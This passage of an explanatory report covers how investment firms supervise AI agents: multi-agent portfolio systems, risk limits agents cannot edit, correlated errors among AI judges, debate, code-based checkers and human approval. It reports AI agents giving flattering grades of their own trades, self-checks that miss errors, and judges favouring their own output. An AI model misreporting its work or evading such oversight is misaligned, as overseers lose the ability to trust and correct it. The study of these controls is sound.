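The system that Ang and colleagues built for large institutions combines most of these forms of supervision. One agent classifies the state of the economy. Others forecast the return on each of 18 asset classes, such as American growth stocks or gold. Each works out its forecast in several ways and then judges the results. In the March 2026 run, an automatic blend of methods predicted 8.2 percent a year for American growth stocks, and the agent cut this to 6.2 percent because the shares looked expensive.

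Next, 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method. Nineteen use standard methods, and one searches for a method the others don't use. The last makes its portfolio as different as it can from the average of the others while keeping a reasonable Sharpe ratio.

A risk agent then reports on every portfolio but does not vote. Each of the 21 agents reviews two rivals, for a total of 42 reviews. Each agent also ranks its five favourite portfolios, which receive from five points down to one, and flags the worst, which loses two points. The final ranking gives 40 percent of the weight to these votes and 60 percent to measures such as the Sharpe ratio in a backtest. The agents that built the top five portfolios revise them, and an agent acting as chief investment officer decides how to combine all the candidates.

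In March, maximum diversification, a method for finding assets whose risks offset one another, scored 96 out of 100 points. The chief investment officer agent gave it 3.1 percent of the final mix and gave the largest share, 11.1 percent, to the method that ranked 19th.

| Method | What it does | Rank | Share of final mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum diversification | Seeks assets whose risks offset one another | 1 | 3.1% |
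| Black-Litterman | Adjusts market weights toward the forecasts | 2 | 3.3% |
| Risk parity | Takes equal risk from each asset | 3 | 5.1% |
| Volatility targeting | Scales holdings to reach a set level of risk | 18 | 6.7% |
| Market-cap weight | Holds assets in proportion to their market value | 19 | 11.1% |
| Adversarial diversifier | Dissents deliberately | 21 | 2.7% |

The five highest-ranked methods together received 22.1 percent of the mix, and the five lowest-ranked received 28.2 percent. An equal split would have given each method 4.8 percent.

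Ang and colleagues consider this gap intentional, because the reviews and the vote are meant to find technical errors, prompt revisions and reveal disagreements, while setting the weights is a separate decision. The chief investment officer agent favoured portfolios close to the average of all 21, on the grounds that return forecasts are unreliable late in an economic cycle, so a portfolio similar to those many methods produce is safer than any single favourite. Maximum diversification was popular, but its portfolio was far from the average.

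Spreading money across many methods is a sensible response to poor forecasts, but it meant the vote had little effect. All 21 portfolios received a share, including the one that 18 agents had flagged as the worst. The reviews may still have improved the five revised portfolios, but testing this would require running the system with and without the reviews. A method's closeness to the average also depends on which methods people put on the list. Adding three more that resemble market-cap weighting would move the average toward market-cap weighting and make it look even safer.

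As Ang and colleagues stress, the run is not evidence of good performance. It was a single run of a system whose output can vary between runs, and look-ahead bias prevented them from backtesting it cleanly. In the simulation since 1996, a mix of 60 percent stocks and 40 percent bonds had a drawdown of 34.3 percent, worse than the portfolio's, but they attribute most of the difference to the portfolio holding less in stocks. Their commercial interest in Altbridge, which Azimbayev and Kim run, is another reason for caution.

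### Rules that the agents cannot edit

A trading system called Steward leaves more of the supervision to ordinary code. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes its nine AI agents. Four read news, company filings, economic data and share prices, and a portfolio manager agent uses their reports to choose positions. Code then turns those choices into orders, blocks any purchase that would put more than 20 percent of the account into one position or 40 percent into one sector, and stops all buying after a 3 percent loss in a day.

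The risk manager, another AI agent, receives only plans that pass these limits. It can reject or change a plan, but it cannot approve anything the code has blocked. If it fails to give a valid answer, the system rejects the plan. In Ang and colleagues' design, by contrast, the risk agent itself enforces the hard limits on which assets are permitted and how far the portfolio may stray from its benchmark.

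Both systems can rewrite some of their own instructions based on their results. Ang and colleagues bar their learning agent from changing the client's policy or the compliance instructions, and a person must approve its larger changes. Steward's learning agent can only add or withdraw short notes in the instructions of six agents, which do not include the risk manager. No agent can edit the code that contains the risk rules.

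Feng and colleagues ran Steward for 102 trading days between April and September 2026, using live prices but no real money. The AI risk manager rejected 4 of 90 plans and made 146 smaller changes. The researchers then simulated the portfolio manager's choices with and without the risk manager's changes. With the changes, the portfolio returned 12.2 percent with an annual volatility of 11.9 percent, compared with a return of 11.6 percent and a volatility of 15.0 percent without them. This is encouraging evidence for an AI risk manager, but the test covered less than half a year, during which American stocks rose by 12.4 percent.

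The practice account gained only 5.0 percent, largely because it held much more cash than the portfolio manager intended. Its Sharpe ratio of 1.39 over 102 days gives a t-statistic of about 0.9, which is too low to show skill.

Feng and colleagues tested the hard limits over a longer period, applying them without a language model to 50 sets of random stock purchases between 2015 and 2026. The limits reduced the worst drawdown in all 50 sets, lowering the median from 37 percent to 28 percent, and left the Sharpe ratio unchanged.

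### When the checker shares the analyst's blind spot

Suppose an AI analyst makes a serious error in 10 of every 100 memos, and an AI checker misses 20 percent of errors. If their mistakes are independent, two bad memos get through. But if they share a blind spot that covers half of the analyst's errors, the checker misses all five of those and one of the other five, so six bad memos get through. For example, both might treat a rise in a company's reported assets as growth when a new accounting rule caused it.

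| Checkers of the same kind | Bad memos that get through, independent mistakes | Bad memos that get through, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 5.04 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5 |

Adding more checkers of the same kind as the first never brings the number of bad memos below 5. But if the second checker is of a different kind and misses 20 percent of all errors, including those in the blind spot, the number falls from 6 to 1.2.

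The blind spot is easy to overlook in testing. A fund might plant errors in memos, such as misplaced decimal points, and find that the checker misses only 20 percent of them. But the checker misses 60 percent of the analyst's own errors, so a fund should test it on those.

Each extra checker is likely to add false alarms, which limits how many are worth having. Of 2,000 memos a week, 200 contain a serious error, and the checker with the blind spot catches 80 of them. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of the 1,800 sound memos, it raises 90 false alarms, so more than half of its warnings are wrong.

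### How alike are language models' mistakes?

Models from different companies share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

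In a later study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had newer models judge which of two answers was better and compared their choices with an answer key. They estimated how much independent evidence a panel provides using the same adjustment that applies to correlated investment bets. The main panel had ten judges, built from five small open models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. The table shows three other panels on a shared set of 400 questions.

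| Panel | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 leading models and 5 small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Any two of the three leading models in the middle row were both wrong 7.7 times as often as two independent judges would be. If each judge errs on 8 percent of questions, two independent judges would both be wrong on 0.64 percent, and two of these models would both be wrong on about 4.9 percent. So when one of the models is wrong, the other would also be wrong about 60 percent of the time.

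Some of the shared errors could be mistakes in the answer key, which would make the models look more alike than they are. Independence is also useful only alongside accuracy. The panel of 11 contained far more independent evidence than the three leading models, but its majority was right less often because several of its members were weak. The mixed panel did better on a second set of questions, where the leading models were much less accurate.

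Majority voting can even do worse than a single good judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. On one set of questions, the best single model was right 84.2 percent of the time and the majority 77.7 percent. On another set, the nine models agreed unanimously on about a third of the questions, and 9 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong. Some of these errors are debatable, because many of the sentences were ambiguous and the right answer was whatever most of 100 human readers had chosen. Legal questions have firmer answers, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The best of 15 models was right on 90.5 percent of questions, and the majority on 84.3 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the right answer often lost the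 vote.

Shared mistakes also make an AI judge biased. A judge marks the analyst's wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrate models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. Judges also underrate stronger models, because they mark down correct answers to questions they would have got wrong.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model right 67 percent of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model was right only 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent. All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own. Even with accuracy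 controlled for, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges.

The choice of judge can also determine which AI analyst a fund buys. In *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), four AI judges rated models on capital-markets work. GPT-5.5 ranked itself first, Gemini ranked Claude Opus first, and the other two ranked Claude Sonnet first. Epoch AI's staff found in their tests that models preferred their own output to better human work.

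### Debate and weaker judges

A fund may want an older, trusted model to supervise a newer and more capable one. One proposed method is debate, with the older model as judge. The judge may be unable to solve a problem itself but still able to tell which of two opponents has exposed a flaw in the other's argument.

Debate helped people more than it helped AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People chose the true statement 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent of the time afterwards. Hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for either side, did not help. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6 percent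 is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

AI judges were much more accurate before debate, and debate had mixed effects on them. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. When several copies of the same model discussed a case, correct minorities gave up their answers more often than incorrect ones. A fund that has its AI judges confer before voting could therefore lose a correct objection.

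*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems. The critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and the judge then decided whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers.

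In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a fund could easily test for both conditions before relying on a critic. A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

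Earlier experiments help explain why results vary so much. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate has been most useful when the debaters could read a document the judge could not see, because they brought out the relevant passages. An investment committee is often in the judge's position, since its members will not have read every 200-page filing. Elasky and colleagues also cite work by Engels and others in which every method of supervision, including debate, succeeded less often as the gap between the supervisor and the stronger model grew.

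Researchers have found that a strong model can learn from a weaker model's answers and then outperform it. Goel and colleagues studied 12 such pairs and found that the strong model gained more when the two made different mistakes. That result concerns training, so it does not show that a weak model can catch a strong one's errors in daily use.

### Checks with a definite answer

AI supervision works best when a document or a calculation can settle the question. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 190 wrong answers from AI agents working on financial questions. About 76 percent involved missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and 17 percent involved a wrong definition or method. Only 1 percent were accounting or arithmetic errors. A language model sorted the errors and no person checked its work, so these shares are approximate.

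A supervisor that only repeated the analyst's arithmetic would therefore catch very little. In one case, an agent had to say how important one division was to Caterpillar, the machinery maker. It calculated the division's share of the whole company's revenue and got 19.1 percent. The arithmetic was correct, but the agent should have used the combined revenue of the company's reportable segments as the denominator, which gives 17.5 percent.

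Guan and colleagues built a checker that splits the work between a language model and ordinary code. The language model identifies each figure in an answer, along with its period and units, and quotes the source. The code confirms that the quotation appears in the source and contains the figure, then applies fixed rules, such as requiring both sides of a comparison to cover the same period. The checker accepts an answer only if it passes every relevant test, and abstains if evidence is missing.

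On facts that companies had filed with the SEC in machine-readable form, this checker was right in 97.0 percent of the cases it ruled on. A language model acting alone as judge was right in 58.0 percent and tended to reject correct answers. When AI agents answered more open financial questions, 46.8 percent of their answers were right. That share rose to 56.4 percent among the answers the language model judge accepted and to 76.7 percent among those the new checker accepted. This is a large improvement, but nearly a quarter of the answers the new checker accepted were still wrong.

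The financial checks in *FormaFin* (2026) also rely on code. A small language model turns each debt clause into a formula for how much more a company may borrow, and the checker accepts another model's answer only if it matches the formula's result. One weak model answered 24.1 percent of the questions correctly, but 99.0 percent of the answers that the checker accepted from it were right. The checker also caught 95.6 percent of a leading model's errors, though it wrongly flagged about 5 percent of correct answers. So a small model can supervise a much stronger one on tasks where it can write down a rule and leave the calculation to code.

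An agent that reviews its own work is less dependable. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. When the agents reported an error in their own work, they were right 93 percent of the time. But they found only 61 percent of their errors, and when they found nothing wrong, their answer was correct only about half the time.

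That last figure depends on how difficult the work is. Suppose an analyst gets 90 of 100 answers right, and its self-check passes 90 percent of the right answers and 39 percent of the wrong ones, as these agents' checks did. About 95 percent of the answers that pass are then right (81 of about 85), although the self-check lets through about four of the ten errors.

An imperfect checker can also direct people's attention. *AgentFinVQA* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about financial charts and sends a person the 19 percent of answers most likely to be wrong. But only 68 percent of the remaining answers were exactly right, so a fund that checked only the flagged answers would still accept many errors.

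AI judges agree with experts less often as the questions become more open. On questions about company filings, a panel of AI judges in *Fin-RATE* (2026) agreed with human ratings about 89 to 90 percent of the time, though it had been tuned to maximize that agreement. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three models matched the majority view of financial analysts on 90.4 percent of 4,052 specific points in research reports. In *ICBCBench* (2026), AI judges agreed with experts on which of two whole reports was better 72.9 percent of the time. The experts agreed with one another slightly less often than that, so the lower figure mostly reflects a harder question.

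Disagreement between judges is useful information. When the three models in *FinResearchBench II* were split, the analysts were also split 60 percent of the time. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), which discusses how financial firms should test language models, recommends sending such cases to an expert instead of averaging the scores. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the models may all make the same mistake.

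### Judging a forecast

*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI judge's rating of the reasoning behind an investment predicts how the investment turns out. Groups of AI agents chose stocks for one quarter at a time, using data from 2021 to 2025, and many groups debated their choices first. GPT-5 scored their reasoning for logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and claims about cause and effect.

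Across 210 runs, the agents' reasoning scores had a correlation of 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio and 0.03 with total return. Neither differed significantly from zero. More detailed instructions raised the average reasoning score from 0.72 to 0.84 but did not consistently raise returns.

The study could not rule out a small benefit. It measured a correlation of 0.07 over 210 runs, so the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.07 and 0.21. A correlation of 0.05 between forecasts and outcomes can be valuable to a manager who makes hundreds of independent bets, but a fund would need far more data to tell whether its AI judge had that much skill.

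Debate affected risk more than returns. It reduced volatility and drawdowns, partly because the agents held more cash. In one debate, four agents began with 10 to 50 percent of their portfolios in cash and held 55 to 61 percent after five rounds. Across the 210 runs, the portfolios beat an equal split among the available stocks only 33 percent of the time.

Huang and colleagues blame some of this on agents giving up their own views too readily. When they limited how much an agent could change its portfolio after hearing criticism, the average Sharpe ratio rose by 0.14. The result fits the argument for independence, but it may have been luck, because this was the only one of several remedies that significantly improved returns, and the effect largely disappeared when they added a third agent.

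Results from Steward suggest that AI agents are also unreliable judges of their own past decisions. One of its agents graded trades each evening and marked 134 of 163 sales as correct. Feng and colleagues used code to track prices after the sales. The positions the agents had chosen to sell went on to gain $19,900, compared with a profit of $800 at the time of sale. Prices were generally rising, which makes any decision to sell look worse in this comparison, and the agents' sales in May spared the account most of a later 24.6 percent fall in semiconductor stocks. Still, the evening grades did not reflect the gains the account missed by selling.

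The same agent made 38 forecasts of the market's direction for the next day, and 37 percent were right. Predicting a rise every day would have been right 54 percent of the time. Code scored each forecast within a day, so the weakness showed up within five months. If the agent had forecast returns over the next year, none of its forecasts could have been scored yet.

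## Which checks still need a person?

*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) provides a rare record of what a person stops after every automatic check has passed. The AI trading agent AllPath traded a practice account at live prices from August 2026 and proposed changes to its own trading rules each night. For two and a half weeks, Zhang, the operator, had to approve every change. For the next five weeks, the changes took effect automatically.

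### Code, agent and operator

Each AllPath strategy is a file containing a reason for owning a stock and rules for trading it. The software's bundled example buys $8,000 of Nvidia shares when the price is below $205 and sells them all if the price falls below $170. This selling rule is a stop-loss, which limits the loss on a position.

Ordinary code monitors prices, applies the rules and enforces hard limits on order size and the number of trades a day. It also checks every change to a strategy file. The agent may rewrite its reasons and trading rules, but the code prevents it from giving itself permission to trade without approval or switching off a strategy's monitoring.

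The agent reviews its own work after the market closes. It can look up prices and past trades in up to 12 steps by default, then write a report and propose changes. It cannot place an order or approve anything during this review.

The operator judges whether the strategy makes sense. The approval screen shows each proposed change beside the current file. For an order, it also shows how far the price has moved since the rule called for the trade.

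The agent's first proposal suggests that the nightly review was worthwhile. A rule in its Nvidia strategy was meant to allow further purchases only while the position was below 12 percent of the portfolio. But the rule gave the limit as 12, and the file recorded weights as decimals, so the software read it as 1,200 percent and the limit could never take effect. The agent noticed the error and proposed a correction, which the operator approved. AXA Rosenberg's costly coding error was a similar confusion of units.

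### What changed when approval became automatic

When changes required human approval, the agent proposed six. The operator approved four and rejected two, neither of which the code had flagged. The agent had planned to buy chip stocks at lower prices, but they rose out of reach, so in both rejected changes it proposed buying near the current price. The operator believed that chip companies go through cycles and preferred to wait for the next fall.

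That belief appeared in neither the code nor the agent's proposals. If the operator had written it down as a maximum price for new purchases, the code could have blocked both changes. A person had to form the belief, but perhaps didn't have to apply it each time.

The operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide, and once took 80.7 hours over a weekend. Such delays matter little for changes to a long-term strategy, but even a short delay can matter for an order. In a note about its own trades, the agent estimated that approval took about 20 to 120 minutes for volatile stocks. In one case, the rule was to sell Micron shares above $1,050, but they sold at $1,038.

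Once approval became automatic, 56 changes took effect, each within about two minutes, and the code rejected none. They included 19 new trading rules. The operator removed 11 of these, after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were copies of one rule that the agent had added to four strategies on the same night, so the operator made at most eight separate judgements. As Zhang and Li point out, a removal does not prove that a rule was bad, because the operator may have reorganized a strategy for another reason. Still, the operator evidently kept reviewing the agent's changes, about a week after they took effect.

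The most worrying failure was a gap in monitoring rather than a bad proposal. AllPath's code monitored only strategies marked "active", but all four strategies in use were marked "draft" for days, so their stop-losses were never switched on. Every screen looked normal, and the operator eventually found the problem by hand. AllPath now puts a permanent "not monitored" label on any strategy its code skips.

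By reading the trading journal, the operator also found that the broker's system had reported success without supplying an order number, and that AllPath had recorded trades that never happened. In both cases, the person caught a fault that nobody had thought to write a check for. Code can then look for that fault every day, so a good reviewer gradually has less to review.

This study covers one system and one operator, who is also an author and explained the two vetoes from memory. Neither of AllPath's two accounts could place real-money orders, though one mirrored the operator's own holdings. The market also changed between the two periods, so the comparison cannot show which form of approval was safer.

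There is also no evidence that the vetoes were right. Zhang and Li do not report what the rejected purchases would have earned, and two cases would be too few to judge by even if they did. A veto is an override, so it pays only if the reviewer is right often enough, given how much money each decision saves or loses.

### Do people check what they approve?

During the second period, the operator still had to approve changes that came from conversations with the agent. They approved 53 and rejected one, which may just mean that the agent had written what the operator asked for. We can't tell from a high approval rate alone whether the agent is good or the reviewer is inattentive.

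One way to test a human check is to insert a request that the reviewer should reject. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent that asks permission before running commands, approve 97 percent of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

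An automatic checker blocked 89.0 percent of the same commands. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that it let through, so adding their decisions to the checker's would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6 percent.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the checker the default. Testers also have less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, so a portfolio manager responsible for clients' money would probably do better. But the decline over a session should concern any fund that sends its reviewers dozens of routine requests a day.

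Finance professionals do not always defer to an AI system. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 study in which 27 bankers at a German savings bank each assessed ten personal loans, before and after seeing a machine-learning model's risk rating. Their final recommendations matched the model's 70 percent of the time. The bankers were 3 percentage points less accurate than the model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those figures imply that when a banker and the model disagreed, the banker was right about 45 percent of the time.

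The bankers exercised judgement, but it did not improve the advice. The procedure may have encouraged them to think for themselves, because they had to give their own answer first and saw only the model's risk rating, not its recommendation. Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had taken part. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to emotional trust, so a person's involvement can reassure customers without making the advice more accurate.

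Other professionals relied on a flawed system as much as on a sound one. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which 1,411 banking and human resources staff chose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Some received advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality. Others received advice from a system that used both, and were warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. In a conference summary, Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed the advice in 55 percent of cases whether or not it was biased.

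With two applicants to choose from, 55 percent is close to the 50 percent that random choices would produce, so these people were not obeying blindly. They also had a reason to listen to the biased system, because their pay depended on how the chosen applicants performed and that system had been more accurate in the researchers' tests.

Advice from a chatbot may also make people too confident. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and improved. But everyone forecast the same stock, so a sudden rise in its price could have reversed the result.

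Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and discount evidence against it, seems to be weaker among experts doing familiar work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists and other medical experts, reports 67 cases out of 560 in which an expert switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an image-identification experiment in which cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong AI advice on easy tasks 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the general public. The two groups differ in many ways besides training, so training may not explain the whole gap.

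People also correct fewer AI errors when a correction takes extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment that found this among 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions. Explanations may not help much. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, gave 400 South Korean pension savers either aggressive or conservative AI advice on a hypothetical portfolio. About 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the savers' final choices, and adding a short rationale made no detectable difference.

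A fund can test its reviewers by planting mistakes in the proposals they receive. If the reviewers catch only three out of 20, the approval step offers little protection. Planted mistakes might also keep reviewers alert, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising an AI agent resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a successful task came between the failure and the defect, though these numbers are small. A more reliable finding for a fund may be that people who missed a defect often felt very confident, so asking reviewers how carefully they checked would not reveal the problem.

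### Before, afterwards or by written limits

A fund can have a person approve each action, review the agent's work afterwards, or list the agent's permitted actions in a mandate and enforce as much of it as possible in code. Senior managers remain accountable under all three.

| Control | Speed | Main cost | Errors it catches best | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Minutes to days | Reviewers' attention and missed prices | Large mistakes that a reviewer has time to study | Mistakes among many routine requests |
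| Review afterwards | No delay | Losses before the review | Poor patterns of decisions and unforeseen faults | Mistakes that do all their damage at once |
| Mandate and hard limits | Immediate | Writing and updating the rules | Breaches of a known rule | Bad decisions within the rules |

Suppose an agent makes 50 changes to its strategies in a month, and ten of them are bad. Each bad change loses $500 a day until someone removes it. If the fund reviews changes after eight days, the bad ones cost $40,000. Requiring approval first would delay the 40 good changes overnight, which might cost $250 each, or $10,000 in total.

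Approval then saves the fund money only if the reviewer stops more than a quarter of the bad changes. A careful reviewer who stops 60 percent saves $24,000, for a net gain of $14,000. One who stops 13.6 percent, like the testers in the coding experiment, saves only about $5,400, which leaves the fund worse off. These figures leave out the reviewer's time and any good changes the reviewer rejects.

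If the fund instead reviewed changes after two days, the bad changes would cost only $10,000. Even a perfect reviewer checking changes in advance would then save no more than the delays would cost. For small changes that are easy to reverse, a fund may therefore gain more from reviewing sooner than from requiring approval first. But requiring approval first is better for an order that would double the fund's leverage, because the loss could come before any review.

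People also seem to engage more with a plan than with individual steps. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of its requests for single actions. Some of those rejections probably reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake in the plan, but a fund also wants its committee to express its preferences at that stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes similar practices on major agent platforms, such as reviewing plans before the agent starts work. It also cites Microsoft's argument that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person.

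An approval request must also state the consequences of the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about AI agents. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval request had not made the action's effect clear. A fund's reviewer who sees "buy $200,000 of the furniture maker" has much less information than one who also sees that the purchase would raise housing stocks to 30 percent of the fund's portfolio.

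Deciding which cases to send to a person is itself difficult. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged whether 125 actions by AI agents were risky. Their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The amount of human review needed also depends on how well a system flags its own doubtful answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its cases and the other 29.6 percent. At 2,000 memos a week, that would mean 784 reviews for the first system and 592 for the second.

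Checking every fact is a poor use of a reviewer's time. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos averaging 54 financial claims each. Official filings contradicted fewer than 2 percent of the claims, but about four in ten memos contained at least one such error. At two minutes a claim, a person would spend nearly two hours on each memo and find fewer than one error on average. An AI supervisor that uses code to compare figures with filings is better suited to this work and leaves the reviewer free to judge whether the argument makes sense.

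A mandate avoids the problem of tired reviewers, but it can go out of date. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that firms state how independently an agent may act, where it may operate, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. The statement would lapse after a material change, such as a new underlying model or broader access to the firm's systems. If a firm stated that a person approved each important action, approval logs showing automatic acceptance would disprove the claim. The proposal is a working draft, and nobody has yet shown that it prevents losses.

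### Who will train the reviewers?

Reviewing a strategy takes experience, and AI may be removing the work that builds it. Morningstar calls this "the oversight trap". AI makes sporadic, plausible mistakes that only an expert is likely to notice. It also takes over the summaries, earnings analyses and company profiles that used to teach junior analysts what to look for.

AI could lead investment firms to hire fewer junior analysts, but the available figures don't show that it has. Boston Consulting Group estimated in April 2026 that AI could free up 50 to 65 percent of "traditional junior-heavy analyst" work, according to eFinancialCareers. Firms could use that time to train their juniors instead of hiring fewer. The same article cites a KPMG survey in which only 19 percent of asset management and private equity firms had deployed AI agents, so most firms have had little chance to see the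 effect on their staff.

Experienced reviewers may lose skills too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising automated work gradually weakens the skills needed to supervise it, because people get less practice at gathering evidence and reasoning through a problem. It recommends rotating reviewers and giving people regular work that preserves their skills. The paper argues for a position, and much of its evidence comes from fields such as programming and essay writing. However, Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Abdel-Karim and others, which found that people who work closely with an AI system can learn from it and reflect more deeply on their own reasoning.

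A shortage of senior reviewers would take years to appear. Suppose a firm has ten senior reviewers who each stay for ten years, and one in three junior analysts becomes a senior reviewer after eight years. The firm must hire three juniors a year to replace the seniors who leave. If it cuts that to one, the number of seniors stays at ten for eight years, then gradually falls toward three or four.

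A research head at Morningstar told Investment Week that the team was automating its ratings notes while developing a programme to make its analysts "AI-native". But learning to use AI tools is different from learning to value a company. A firm could teach valuation by having juniors write down their own view of a stock before they read the AI's memo, and then discuss the differences with a senior colleague. This takes longer than reading the memo alone, but it also gives the firm a second opinion that the AI has not influenced.

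Morningstar also suggests that AI may eventually do much of the reviewing, in which case a firm would need fewer experts. But if a firm stops training juniors now and AI does not take over that work, the firm would notice the shortage of experts only after about eight years, and would then need another eight to train replacements.
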